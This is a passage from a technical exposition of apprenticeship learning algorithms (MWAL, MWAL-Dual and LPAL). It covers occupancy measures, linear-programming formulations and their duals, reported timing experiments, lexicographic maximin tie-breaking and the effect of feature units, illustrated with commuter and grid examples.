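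In other cases the distribution of outcomes changes. Suppose each step at home is worth 1 in the example with γ = 0.5. The mixture earns either 2 or 1, with equal probability, so its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the stationary policy stays N times before leaving, it earns 2 − 2^(−N). Its total also has a mean of 1.5, but the variance is 0.15.

The conversion can also increase the variance of the discounted total. Suppose a commuter can take the motorway or the back roads in each direction, and the motorway is 9 minutes faster in the morning but 10 minutes slower in the evening. With γ = 0.9 and one step per trip, the evening's 10 minutes count as 9, so taking the motorway both ways has the same discounted total as taking the back roads both ways. An equal mixture of those two habits therefore has the same total every day. If the evening state doesn't record the morning's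 road, the stationary policy chooses again at random in the evening. It then does 9 minutes better than the mixture on a quarter of days and 9 minutes worse on another quarter.

The occupancy measure still determines an upper bound on the variance. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) proves that the variance of the discounted total is at most ν²/(1 − γ)², where ν² is the variance of the reward at a single step, with steps weighted by their discounts. Two policies with the same x have the same ν², so the same bound applies to both. In the example with the home state, the bound is 0.75, well above both actual variances.

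The conversion can also break the link between choices within a run. In the motorway example, the mixture always uses the same road in both directions, while the stationary policy uses different roads on half of the days. If the reward depended on whether the two roads matched, the evening state would have to record the morning's choice, since rewards depend only on the current state and action. The stationary policy could then use that record to match the roads as the mixture does. The conversion can therefore lose only patterns that don't affect expected reward in the model. People may still care about those patterns, for example because a car that switches roads at random is harder to predict. Syed considers stationary policies easier to understand than mixed ones. He is surely right when the mixture is a list of thousands of policies, but in this example "the same road both ways" is a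 simpler rule than two separate random choices.

### MWAL-Dual

MWAL-Dual is a version of MWAL in which Syed and colleagues build in the conversion. In round t, it finds a best response to the trial weights w_t by solving a linear program:

maximize Σ_{s,a} (w_t·φ(s, a)) x(s, a) subject to the flow constraints

The solution x_t is the occupancy measure of an optimal policy for w_t. The feature expectations of that policy are the weighted sums Σ φ(s, a) x_t(s, a), so the algorithm needs no separate procedure to evaluate it. The weights then change exactly as in MWAL. After T rounds, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures and returns the stationary policy

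π_A(a|s) = Σₜ x_t(s, a) / Σ_{a′} Σₜ x_t(s, a′)

The "dual" in the name refers to the linear program, which is the dual of the one more commonly used to solve an MDP. Since the conversion preserves value for every reward, MWAL's performance guarantee applies unchanged to the stationary policy. The algorithm can also store a running total of the x_t instead of a list of policies. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, that total takes 65,536 numbers, however many rounds the algorithm plays.

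Solving the equations Ax = b from the uniqueness proof gives the occupancy measure of any stationary policy, so the conversion doesn't require the linear program. A designer can run ordinary MWAL or the projection algorithm and then convert the result, which may be preferable because MWAL-Dual was the slowest of the algorithms that Syed and colleagues timed. Both the linear program and these equations require the transition probabilities. Syed mentions a form of Q-learning, developed by Wang and colleagues, that works with occupancy measures without requiring those probabilities.

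MWAL-Dual solves T linear programs that have the same constraints and differ only in the trial weights. LPAL replaces them with a single program that maximizes the worst margin directly.

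## Solving the game with one linear program

LPAL finds the occupancy measure x that maximizes the smallest margin over the expert. Each margin is linear in x, but their minimum is not, so it can't serve directly as the objective of a linear program. The standard remedy is to add a variable B, require B to be no larger than any of the margins, and maximize B. At the optimum, B equals the smallest margin.

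### LPAL line by line

The program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire has two unknowns, the number B and the vector x:

maximize B

subject to

1. B ≤ Σ_{s,a} φ_i(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_E,i for every feature i
2. Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s) for every state s
3. x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The sum in line 1 is the apprentice's total on feature i, so the right side is that total minus the expert's estimated total. Lines 2 and 3 are the flow constraints, which ensure that x is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. LPAL returns that policy, which chooses each action in a state with probability equal to the action's share of visits to that state. The program doesn't include the reward weights w because the adversary's best response to a fixed policy puts all the weight on one feature, and line 1 covers every feature.

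The linear program has |S||A| + 1 variables, |S| equations and k inequalities, plus the constraint that x be nonnegative. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, LPAL therefore adds one variable and 64 inequalities to the flow constraints. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include a negated copy of the feature, which adds only one more inequality.

### The commuter's program

The commuter's choice can be written as an MDP whose first state is a fork, where the commuter picks route A, B or C and then stays on it. The three choices at the fork have occupancies a, b and c. No road leads back to the fork, so its flow constraint is a + b + c = 1. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy x of route A after the fork satisfies x = 0.9a + 0.9x, so x = 9a. Adding the a from the fork gives 10a discounted steps on A, and likewise 10b on B and 10c on C.

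An expert who always takes C has totals of 5 on safety and 5 on speed. After substitution, the program is to maximize B subject to

B ≤ 9a + 3b + 5c − 5 (safety)

B ≤ 3a + 9b + 5c − 5 (speed)

a + b + c = 1, with a, b, c ≥ 0

Adding half of each inequality gives B ≤ 6a + 6b + 5c − 5 = 1 − c, so B cannot exceed 1. Setting a = b = 1/2 and c = 0 makes both right sides equal to 1. The solution is therefore the equal mixture of A and B, with a total margin of 1, or 0.1 per step, as before.

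For the commuter who takes A three days out of four and C on the fourth, only the expert's totals change, to 8 and 3.5. The same addition gives B ≤ 0.25 − c, and B reaches 0.25 when a = 7/8 and b = 1/8. MWAL approached these proportions through a repeating cycle of eight rounds, while LPAL finds them by solving one linear program.

### The guarantee, and why the error counts twice

Suppose that each estimated total μ̂_E,i is within ε of the true μ_E,i, and that the solver finds an exact optimum B*. Then LPAL's policy π_A satisfies

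V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε

for every allowed reward. The proof uses the estimate once to bound B* and once to return to the expert's true totals.

1. A maximin policy beats the true totals by at least v* on every feature, so it beats the estimated totals by at least v* − ε. It is one of the policies the program may choose, and hence B* ≥ v* − ε.
2. By line 1, μ_i(π_A) ≥ μ̂_E,i + B* for every i. The estimate is at least μ_E,i − ε, so μ_i(π_A) ≥ μ_E,i + v* − 2ε.
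3. The reward weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so averaging these inequalities with the true weights gives the result.

The full loss of 2ε can occur. Suppose the expert always takes A = (0.9, 0.3), route D = (0.9, 0.1) is also available, and the estimate is (0.92, 0.28) per step. No route has a safety above 0.9, so the highest possible worst margin is −0.02. Speed needs to reach only 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26, which a policy achieves by taking D one time in five and A otherwise. The solver may return that policy, whose speed is 0.04 below the expert's true speed, twice the error in the estimate.

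MWAL must use part of the permitted shortfall to cover the adversary's regret, while LPAL has no such regret to cover. For ten features, a failure probability of 0.05 and a shortfall of 0.1 per step, MWAL's theorem requires 10,800 demonstrations because it allows an error of only 0.033 in each estimate. LPAL can allow an error of 0.05, which reduces the number to about 4,800 under the same formula from Hoeffding's inequality. MWAL could approach that number only by playing many more rounds.

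In his thesis, Syed proves a version for exact expert totals and a solver that stops within ε of the optimum, with a loss of ε instead of 2ε. An approximate solver can also violate the flow constraints slightly. Syed's theorem does not cover this case, but the uniqueness argument for occupancy measures extends to it. If the absolute violations sum to ρ, each of the recovered policy's feature totals differs from the corresponding sum in line 1 by at most ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a total violation of one millionth changes each feature total by at most one hundred-thousandth.

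### The dual program

Every linear program that maximizes something has a dual, a minimization program with the same optimal value whenever an optimum exists. To derive LPAL's dual, attach a multiplier w_i ≥ 0 to the inequality for feature i and a multiplier u(s), of either sign, to the flow equation for state s. Adding the constraints to the objective with these multipliers and collecting terms gives

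B (1 − Σᵢ w_i) + Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) [ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} θ(s, a, s′) u(s′) − u(s) ] + Σ_s α(s) u(s) − w·μ̂_E

For any B and x that satisfy the constraints, this expression is at least B. It therefore gives an upper limit on the game value, provided that it stays bounded as B and x vary freely, with x nonnegative. B can take any value, so its coefficient must be zero and the w_i must sum to 1. Each x(s, a) can grow without limit, so no bracket may be positive. The lowest upper limit then solves

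minimize Σ_s α(s) u(s) − w·μ̂_E

subject to u(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} θ(s, a, s′) u(s′) for every s and a

w_i ≥ 0 and Σᵢ w_i = 1

The multipliers w are the adversary's reward weights. The adversary does not appear explicitly in LPAL, but maximizing B requires w to be a probability distribution.

For fixed w, the numbers u(s) are upper bounds on the best achievable value from each state. To see this, replace each u(s) by the largest right side over the actions. The inequality ensures that this never raises u(s). Repeating the replacement is value iteration, which converges to the optimal values, so u must have been at least as large as those values from the start. The optimal values themselves satisfy the constraint, so they are the best choice of u, and the dual reduces to

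min_w [ max_π w·μ(π) − w·μ̂_E ]

This is the expert's smallest regret under any allowed weights, the same quantity the minimax theorem gave for the game in which the adversary moves first. When we added half of each inequality in the commuter's program, we were using the dual solution w = (0.5, 0.5).

The dual weights also measure how sensitive the result is to the demonstrations. If the dual solution is unique and the expert's estimated total on feature i rises by a small amount δ, then B* falls by w_i δ. Suppose the estimate for route C is (0.52, 0.48) per step instead of (0.5, 0.5). The errors cancel under equal weights, so the solver still reports a margin B* of 0.1 per step. But the apprentice now takes A about 53% of the time, and its true margins are 0.12 on safety and 0.08 on speed, so the guaranteed margin is only 0.08.

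A designer can also add beliefs about the weights to the dual as linear constraints, such as w₁ ≥ 2w₂ for the commuter who is sure that safety matters at least twice as much as speed. The multipliers on the value inequalities then give the occupancy measure of the apprentice's policy.

### The dual weights are not the expert's motives

The dual weights are the ones that minimize the expert's regret, and they may differ from the true weights of the reward the expert was pursuing. The expert on route C has a regret of 0.1 per step under equal weights. If the commuter's true weights are (0.9, 0.1), route A has a value of 0.84 and C only 0.5, so the true regret is 0.34. The dual still returns (0.5, 0.5), because all other weights give C a larger regret.

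Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, derived this dual with costs in place of rewards and characterized its solutions. If the expert is optimal for the true weights, the dual solutions are exactly the weights for which the expert is optimal. These include the true weights but may include many others. For example, if the expert always takes A, every w that gives safety at least half the weight is a solution. This result doesn't require the expert's policy to be stationary.

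When the expert is suboptimal, Kamoutsi and colleagues prove only that every maximin policy is optimal for the dual weights. A policy that is optimal for those weights may not be maximin, so it is unsafe to solve the dual for its weights and then plan for them alone. The same was true of MWAL's averaged weights.

A designer who wants to recover a plausible reward needs another criterion for choosing among the solutions. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use closeness to a guess ĉ at the cost function. They minimize the expert's regret plus α times the squared distance between the cost and ĉ, where α is now a number that sets how much the guess counts. With α = 0, costs that explain the expert equally well score the same.

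The method was tested on a shop that orders stock each period, with a true order cost of 3, holding cost of 0.5 and selling price of 15. The expert acted as if the order cost were 5 and the holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. Starting from a guess of (4, 2, 14) for these three values, the method recovered (3.4, 2.3, 14.1). Its policy clearly improved on the expert's, ordering the optimal amounts except at the five highest stock levels. But the recovered values are close to the guess, and the holding cost is further from the truth than the guess was, so the guess accounts for much of the improvement.

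A second experiment, on a grid with obstacles, shows that a policy can reveal little about the costs behind it. The guess at the costs marked a random half of the obstacles and goals. Small positive values of α brought the learned costs closer to the true ones, but the apprentice's policy closely resembled the one learned with α = 0.

One can also keep every plausible reward instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same duality to describe every reward under which each of several demonstrators is within a stated tolerance of optimal. This set is defined by the value inequalities above and one more inequality per demonstrator, all linear. For the commuter on C, a tolerance of 0.2 per step allows any reward that gives safety a weight between one third and two thirds. No reward meets a tolerance below 0.1, the value of the game.

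### How fast LPAL ran

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three versions of MWAL on square grids. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of sending it to a random state. They divided each grid into equal square regions and used one feature per region, set to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. In each trial, they drew sparse random reward weights, used an optimal policy for those weights as the expert, and gave the algorithms the expert's exact feature expectations. They recorded the time each algorithm took to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value, averaged over 10 trials on a desktop computer.

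Two of the three MWAL versions differ only in the planner. One uses value iteration, and the other uses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. The third version is MWAL-Dual. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

| Grid | Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6 | 6 | 47 | 1.5 |
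| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 9 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was the fastest in every test. The speedup of up to two orders of magnitude cited in the abstract matches the result on the 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, where LPAL was about 208 times as fast as MWAL with value iteration. On the largest grid, which had 64 features, it was only 3.2 times as fast, so the hundredfold gain applies to problems with many features rather than many states.

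Much of that gain may come from the way these versions of MWAL evaluate a policy. On the 48 by 48 grid, MWAL with value iteration took about one second per feature regardless of the number of features, which suggests that it spent nearly all its time computing feature expectations one by one. This is consistent with the worst-case bounds, in which one sweep of planning takes about |S|²|A| operations and one sweep of evaluation takes about k|S|². With four actions and 64 features, evaluation therefore takes 16 times as many operations per sweep as planning.

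MWAL could avoid most of that work by solving one set of equations per round for the policy's occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues did not time this variant with an ordinary planner. MWAL-Dual does compute the feature expectations from the occupancy measure, and it took only 42% longer when the number of features grew from 64 to 2,304. With 2,304 features it was faster than the other two versions of MWAL, although it was by far the slowest on the large grids.

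MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours on the 256 by 256 grid, about 51 times as long as LPAL. Syed and colleagues suspect that the overhead of calling the solver in every round made it slow. Only the objective changes between rounds, so each solution still satisfies the constraints of the next program. A solver that could start from the previous solution might save much of this time.

LPAL's running time on the 48 by 48 grid first rose with the number of features and then fell. Syed and colleagues suggest that extra constraints can make a linear program easier to solve. The design of the features also helped, because the regions do not overlap. Each state-action pair therefore appears in only one of the feature inequalities, which have 9,216 nonzero coefficients in total, whether there are 64 features or 2,304. With 2,304 features that are nonzero everywhere, such as distances to various points,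 they would have 21 million. The timings don't show how long LPAL would take with features like that.

The 95% target probably helped MWAL, because an iterative method can stop as soon as it is close enough. MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ε², while the running time of a typical linear programming solver grows only with log(1/ε), so a stricter target should increase the linear program's speed advantage.

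These are tests of speed alone, because with one feature per region the game value is zero, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid.

### What limits the size of the problem

Syed gives a typical solver's running time as O(n^3.5 log n log(1/ε)) for a program with about n = |S||A| + k variables and constraints. Doubling the side length of a grid makes n about four times as large, so the n^3.5 factor alone would multiply the time by 128. Going from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256 multiplied LPAL's time by only 7.3. The bound predicts running time poorly for these grids, where LPAL's time grew only slightly faster than the number of states.

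Memory can be a tighter limit than time. If a random move on the 256 by 256 grid can end in any cell, every state-action pair can lead to every state, and the flow constraints written out in full have 17 billion coefficients. The entries of x always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the random moves contribute the same known constant to each cell's equation. Replacing them with that constant leaves about half a million coefficients. This substitution would not work in an environment with many possible next states and no such regularity.

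LPAL also needs all the transition probabilities in advance, since they are the coefficients of the flow constraints. MWAL needs only a planner and a way to evaluate policies, both of which can work from a simulator.

The most serious limitation is that the program has a variable for every state-action pair. In a highway model where each of five other cars can be in any of 60 places, there are about 778 million arrangements of the traffic, even without counting speeds. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore call the exact program intractable for large problems. Later methods approximate it with far fewer variables.

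The timings date from 2008 and come from cvx, a general-purpose optimization package for Matlab, so they are a poor guide to the speed of current solvers and hardware. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported solving a related program for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Their program uses the same flow constraints but averages over sampled rewards, which makes it larger, so comparing its time with LPAL's 31 seconds for 4,096 states doesn't measure progress since 2008.

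In the driving simulator, LPAL's policies earned less reward on average than MWAL's when the reward weights were random, so LPAL's speed is not enough reason to choose it over MWAL.

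## Choosing among policies with the same worst case

Syed and colleagues made this comparison with three experts, each of whom does as well as possible on one feature and poorly or moderately on the other two. If all the true weight is on the expert's best feature, both algorithms exactly match the expert. The last three columns of the table give average values over 10,000 random weight vectors.

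| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Expert's value | LPAL's value | MWAL's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms improve on the expert every time, but MWAL's gain is between 2.6 and 3.6 times LPAL's. The form of the policy does not explain the difference, because all the versions of MWAL behaved identically in this test, including MWAL-Dual, which returns a single stationary policy as LPAL does.

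The explanation is that several policies can tie for the best worst case. Each expert already has the highest possible total on one feature, so v* = 0 for all three. Any policy that equals the expert on that feature and does no worse on the others has a worst margin of zero, so it is an optimal solution of LPAL's program. For the commuter who always takes D = (0.9, 0.1), route A = (0.9, 0.3) is better, but A, D and every mixture of the two are optimal for LPAL. Which one it returns depends on the solver. Some solvers stop at a corner of the set of optimal solutions and others near its middle, which may be why LPAL's gains were only partial.

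MWAL never chooses D here, because A is better whenever speed has any weight, and multiplicative updates never reduce a weight to zero. It chooses A in every round after the first.

### What the random weights measured

The averages in the table are too high for weights that sum to 1. If the weights were drawn uniformly from all such vectors, each feature would have a mean weight of 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two features, so no policy could average more than 20/3, about 6.67. Eight of the nine averages exceed that. They would fit weights drawn separately between 0 and 1, for which the highest possible average is 10. Syed repeats the table in his thesis and says only that the weights were "uniformly sampled", which could describe either distribution. The ranking is the same either way, since normalized weights with equal means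 would multiply every expected value by 2/3.

Under this reading, a policy's score is half the sum of its three feature totals. MWAL's 8.76 with the avoid expert corresponds to a sum of about 17.5, the total for a car that drives at medium speed (7.5), never touches another car (5) and never leaves the road (5). MWAL apparently found the best of the tied policies. No faster speed is safe in this simulator, so a policy that matches the avoid expert on collisions can't do better on either of the other features.

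The test measures how much an algorithm loses when several policies share the best worst case. A high score is weak evidence of robustness, however, because a planner that ignored the demonstrations and gave all three features equal weight would get the highest possible score.

### The lexicographic maximin policy

One way to break such ties is to choose a lexicographic maximin policy. Among the policies that maximize the smallest margin, it maximizes the second smallest, and so on through all k features. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, illustrate the rule with the vectors (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1), which become (2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 6) and (1, 7, 8) when sorted from smallest to largest. The first vector is best because it ties with the second for the largest minimum and has a larger second-smallest entry.

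The designer doesn't rank the features in advance. Whichever feature has the smallest margin under a given policy comes first for that policy.

All lexicographic maximin policies have the same margin on every feature, so they have the same value for any reward weights. Suppose two policies had the same sorted margins but on different features. Averaging them would always produce a better sorted list, so neither could be lexicographic maximin. For example, for the expert on route C, A's margins are (0.4, −0.2) and B's are (−0.2, 0.4). Mixing them equally gives (0.1, 0.1), which has a larger minimum.

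The rule comes from game theory, where Dresher described it in 1961 as a way to profit from an opponent's mistakes. *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) gives a simple example. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Bob may also only pretend to hide a penny, and then she wins nothing. Bob's best strategy is to pretend, so the value of the game is zero, and every strategy is maximin for Alice, including always guessing heads. But if Bob does hide a penny, only guessing heads and tails with equal probability guarantees her half a penny on average.

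Bob's option to tease works like the constant-zero feature in apprenticeship learning. If the designer adds that feature to safety and speed, LPAL may return C, while the lexicographic rule still chooses the equal mixture of A and B, whose sorted margins are (0, 0.1, 0.1). Here the lexicographic rule helps whenever the true weights are not the worst possible ones, even if nobody makes a mistake.

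### One known sign and one unknown sign

Ties also arise whenever the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad. Suppose the designer knows that the commuter values safety, but not whether the commuter likes or dislikes speed. The features are then safety, speed and negated speed. The expert always takes C.

| Policy | Safety margin | Speed margin | Negated-speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
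| Always A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always B | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the expert and mixing A and B in this proportion both have a worst margin of zero. The mixture keeps the expert's average speed of 0.5 and raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7. The mixture is the lexicographic maximin policy, but LPAL could return either policy or any combination of the two.

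MWAL never plays C in this game. Under any weights, the mixture in the table is worth 0.2w₁ more than C, where w₁ is the weight on safety and is always positive. The mixture's value is an average of A's and B's, so at least one of those routes must beat C by at least that much. MWAL's list therefore contains only A and B. The mixture in the table is the only mixture of the two with a worst margin of zero, so MWAL approaches it as its regret shrinks.

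### Why MWAL tends toward this policy

If all features start with equal weight, the weight of feature i in round t is proportional to β raised to the power (t − 1)x̄(i), where x̄(i) is the feature's average rescaled margin so far. The lower a feature's average, the more weight it has. Syed points out that this ordering suggests the algorithm should improve the margins in lexicographic order.

He proves that it does so if the sorted margins of the lexicographic maximin policy are all different and β is close enough to 1. The argument proceeds one feature at a time:

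1. A gap opens between the lowest average margin and the rest, so the weight of the lowest feature grows exponentially relative to the others.
2. Eventually that weight is so large that every best response must give the lowest feature its optimal margin.
3. From then on, all the policies chosen are equal on that feature, so it no longer affects the choice. The remaining weights decide, and the same argument applies to the second-lowest feature.

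Under this condition, even the last policy on MWAL's list is a lexicographic maximin policy once the run is long enough, so the apprentice can use it alone instead of a mixture. The expert on D meets this condition, since A's margins are 0 and 0.2.

The condition is restrictive, since Syed shows that it can hold only if some single deterministic policy is lexicographic maximin and the adversary's only optimal strategy puts all its weight on one feature. It fails for the expert on C with known signs, because both margins of the best mixture are 0.1. It also fails whenever the designer includes both a feature and its negated copy and the apprentice can match the expert, because both margins are then zero.

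### A game in which MWAL loses its way

Without the condition, the algorithm can miss the lexicographic optimum. Syed proves this for a family of 3×4 matrices. Here is one, with its entries read as margins per step over a poor expert.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1** | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **Feature 2** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Feature 3** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

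The first two margins add up to 0.8 for every policy, so the game value is 0.4. Mixing policies 1 and 2 equally gives margins of (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), and mixing policies 3 and 4 equally gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Both mixtures are maximin, but the first is better because its third margin is higher. Yet for any fixed β, the algorithm chooses policy 3 or 4 in all but a limited number of rounds.

Compared with policy 1, policy 3 gains 0.05 on feature 1, loses 0.05 on feature 2 and loses 0.4 on feature 3. It is therefore the better response when

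0.05(w₁ − w₂) > 0.4w₃

At first the algorithm alternates between policies 1 and 2. The weights w₁ and w₂ keep overtaking each other by the same small percentage, while w₃ shrinks in every round because feature 3 has a large margin. Eventually w₃ is too small to outweigh the difference between w₁ and w₂, and the algorithm switches to policies 3 and 4. After that, feature 3 does no better than the other two on average, so its relative weight stops shrinking but stays small.

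Policies 3 and 4 are each a best response to positive weights, so no other policy is at least as good on all three features. But another policy may be at least as good as their mixture on all three, because policies 3 and 4 are best responses to different weights.

Running MWAL for longer can make the policy it returns worse. With β set by MWAL's formula, a run of 1,000 rounds ends before the switch, so the policy keeps the full margin of 0.8 on feature 3. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the switch comes after about 6,800 and the margin falls to 0.67. In a run of 100,000 rounds, it falls to about 0.50. The margins on the first two features stay at about 0.4 throughout, so the worst-case guarantee does not reflect the decline on feature 3.

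### Two ways to repair the algorithm

Syed's remedy, MW(λ), keeps every weight above a minimum. In each round it replaces the weight vector w_t with

(1 − λ)w_t + λu

where u gives all k features equal weight. No weight can then fall below λ/k. In the game above, λ = 0.001 is enough to keep MWAL on policies 1 and 2 for all 10,000 rounds.

Syed proves convergence only for this family of matrices. Each sorted payoff ends up within

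max{ Δ + λ, 12Δ/(λδ) }

of its lexicographic value, where Δ is the regret bound and δ is the gap between the two distinct payoff levels, 0.4 in the example. A small λ makes the second term large, while a large λ costs the apprentice some of its worst-case margin. To guarantee an error of 0.1 on this matrix, without MWAL's rescaling of the payoffs, the formula requires about 20 million rounds. Syed announces that he will apply MW(λ) to apprenticeship learning, but his driving experiments use ordinary MWAL.

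Fourteen years later, Abernethy and colleagues proved a more general result: multiplicative weights converge to the lexicographic maximum of any convex polytope if the learning rate in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The margins that mixed policies can achieve form such a polytope. In the game above, a shrinking rate makes the swings between w₁ and w₂ smaller and smaller, so even a small w₃ can determine which policy is chosen.

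Their proof links the algorithm to the exponential loss,

L_c(x) = Σᵢ exp(−c xᵢ)

where x is the vector of margins and c is a positive number. When c is large, the smallest margin contributes by far the largest term, so reducing the loss means raising that margin first. Suppose x_c minimizes the loss. The term for its smallest margin can't exceed the total loss, which in turn is at most the loss of a lexicographic maximin policy. That is at most k·exp(−cv*), because none of that policy's margins is below v*. Taking logarithms gives

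smallest margin of x_c ≥ v* − (ln k)/c

With ten features and c = 100, the shortfall is at most 0.023. Abernethy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the second-smallest margin but show that every margin after that can converge arbitrarily slowly. A designer with many features therefore can't rely on a short run to get the third-smallest margin right.

Small errors can also have large effects. Suppose the apprentice can reach any point between the margins (0, 0.2, 0.6) and (−0.001, 0.3, 0.3). The lexicographic maximum is the first point. If a solver accepts an error of 0.001 in the worst margin, it may choose the second point to raise the second margin, which lowers the third margin by 0.3. Abernethy and colleagues prove that for a polytope the result becomes accurate once the tolerance is small enough, but in this example the tolerance must be far below 0.001.

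### Breaking ties with more linear programs

LPAL can also find the lexicographic maximin policy if the designer solves a sequence of programs. Miltersen and Sørensen developed the method for ordinary matrix games. Dresher's original procedure listed every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and there can be exponentially many. They describe the set by linear constraints instead. With LPAL's flow constraints in place of the usual constraints on mixed strategies, the procedure is as follows:

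1. Solve LPAL's program to find v*.
2. Find the features that some maximin policy can raise above v*. One program can find them all, because a mixture of policies that each raise a different feature raises all of those features.
3. Require the other features to stay at v* or higher, and maximize the smallest margin among the features found in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of tied policies until no feature can rise further.

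In the commuter example, where speed may be good or bad, LPAL first finds a worst margin of zero. Only the safety margin can rise above zero, so the next program maximizes it while keeping the margins for speed and negated speed at zero or higher. The solution is the mixture with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

Each repetition settles at least one feature, so k features require at most 2k linear programs, each about as large as the first. The driving simulator would need at most six. In the grid experiments, a policy can reach a worst margin of zero only by matching the expert, so the procedure would stop after the first check. Syed and colleagues do not report trying this procedure. Their experiment therefore compares MWAL with a linear program that has no rule for ties, and does not show whether MWAL would still do better than one with such a rule.

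The apprentice's version of the problem is comparatively easy because it has only k margins to sort. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026) deals with games in which each player can have exponentially many pure strategies. In zero-sum games, lexicographic play produces a proper equilibrium, which is a refinement of Nash equilibrium. The classic method for finding a proper equilibrium essentially sorts all the pure strategies by expected payoff.

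A designer might instead prefer to break ties by average performance. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does something similar for planning with uncertain transition probabilities. Among the policies with the best worst-case return, it selects those that also have the highest expected return when the probabilities are not adversarial. LPAL can break ties by average performance with one extra program that keeps the worst margin at v* and maximizes the sum of the margins. This can lead to a different choice from the lexicographic rule. If one policy has margins (0, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0, 0.05, 0.5), the lexicographic rule selects the first and the sum selects the second. The sum is the natural choice for a designer who considers all the features about equally important, and the driving experiment also measured average performance by using random weights.

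Neither rule helps with near ties. Suppose the commuter on D could also take a route E = (0.899, 0.8). Both rules would still select A, giving up 0.5 in speed to avoid losing 0.001 in safety. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests considering policies within ε of the best worst case as a next step, which would include E. MWAL already behaves somewhat like this when it stops early. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it would choose E in about 970 rounds and A in the rest. Some of MWAL's advantage in other environments could therefore come from stopping before it reaches the exact solution.

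### Changing the units of a feature

Syed asks whether an apprentice would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. Adding a constant to a feature does not change the margins, because the apprentice's and the expert's totals change by the same amount. Multiplying a feature by a constant c multiplies its margin by c, which can change the maximin policy.

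When the expert takes C and both signs are known, the maximin policy chooses A with probability

(1 + 2c)/(3(1 + c))

where c is the factor applied to speed. In the original units this is 1/2. Doubling the numbers for speed raises it to 5/9, so the apprentice drives more slowly on average. Larger numbers make a given gain in speed look bigger, and the apprentice can then afford to give more attention to safety. Over all possible units, the probability of A stays between 1/3 and 2/3. The apprentice therefore never does worse than the expert on either feature, but the units decide how it divides the gain between them.

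Lexicographic maximin policies are less sensitive to some of these changes. By Syed's theorem, such a policy stays maximin if the designer rescales all the features that share its lowest margin in the same way, and the margins on the other features remain higher after their own rescaling. In the game with four policies, suppose the designer multiplies feature 3 by 0.75. The mixture of policies 1 and 2 then has margins (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and is still maximin, while the mixture of policies 3 and 4 has margins (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) and is no longer maximin.

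The theorem does not cover the route example, where safety and speed share the lowest margin and the designer rescales only one of them. It guarantees only that the policy remains maximin, not that it remains lexicographic maximin. The overview of Syed's thesis describes the multiplicative-weights algorithm as "particularly insensitive" to units. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, especially as the algorithm does not always find the lexicographic policy.

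Units matter less when v* = 0. The maximin policies are then exactly those that do at least as well as the expert on every feature. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so changing units doesn't change which policies tie. It can still change which of them the lexicographic rule selects. With the fast expert, for example, every maximin policy drives at top speed whatever the units. But if avoiding collisions sometimes means leaving the road, the scales of those two features determine which top-speed policy the rule selects.

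## When the expert's demonstrations are few or unrepresentative

MWAL and LPAL both use an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and their theorems require thousands of demonstrations to make that estimate accurate. A designer may have only a few demonstrations, or may have recordings that show some situations far more often than the expert encounters them.

### How sampling error changes the policy

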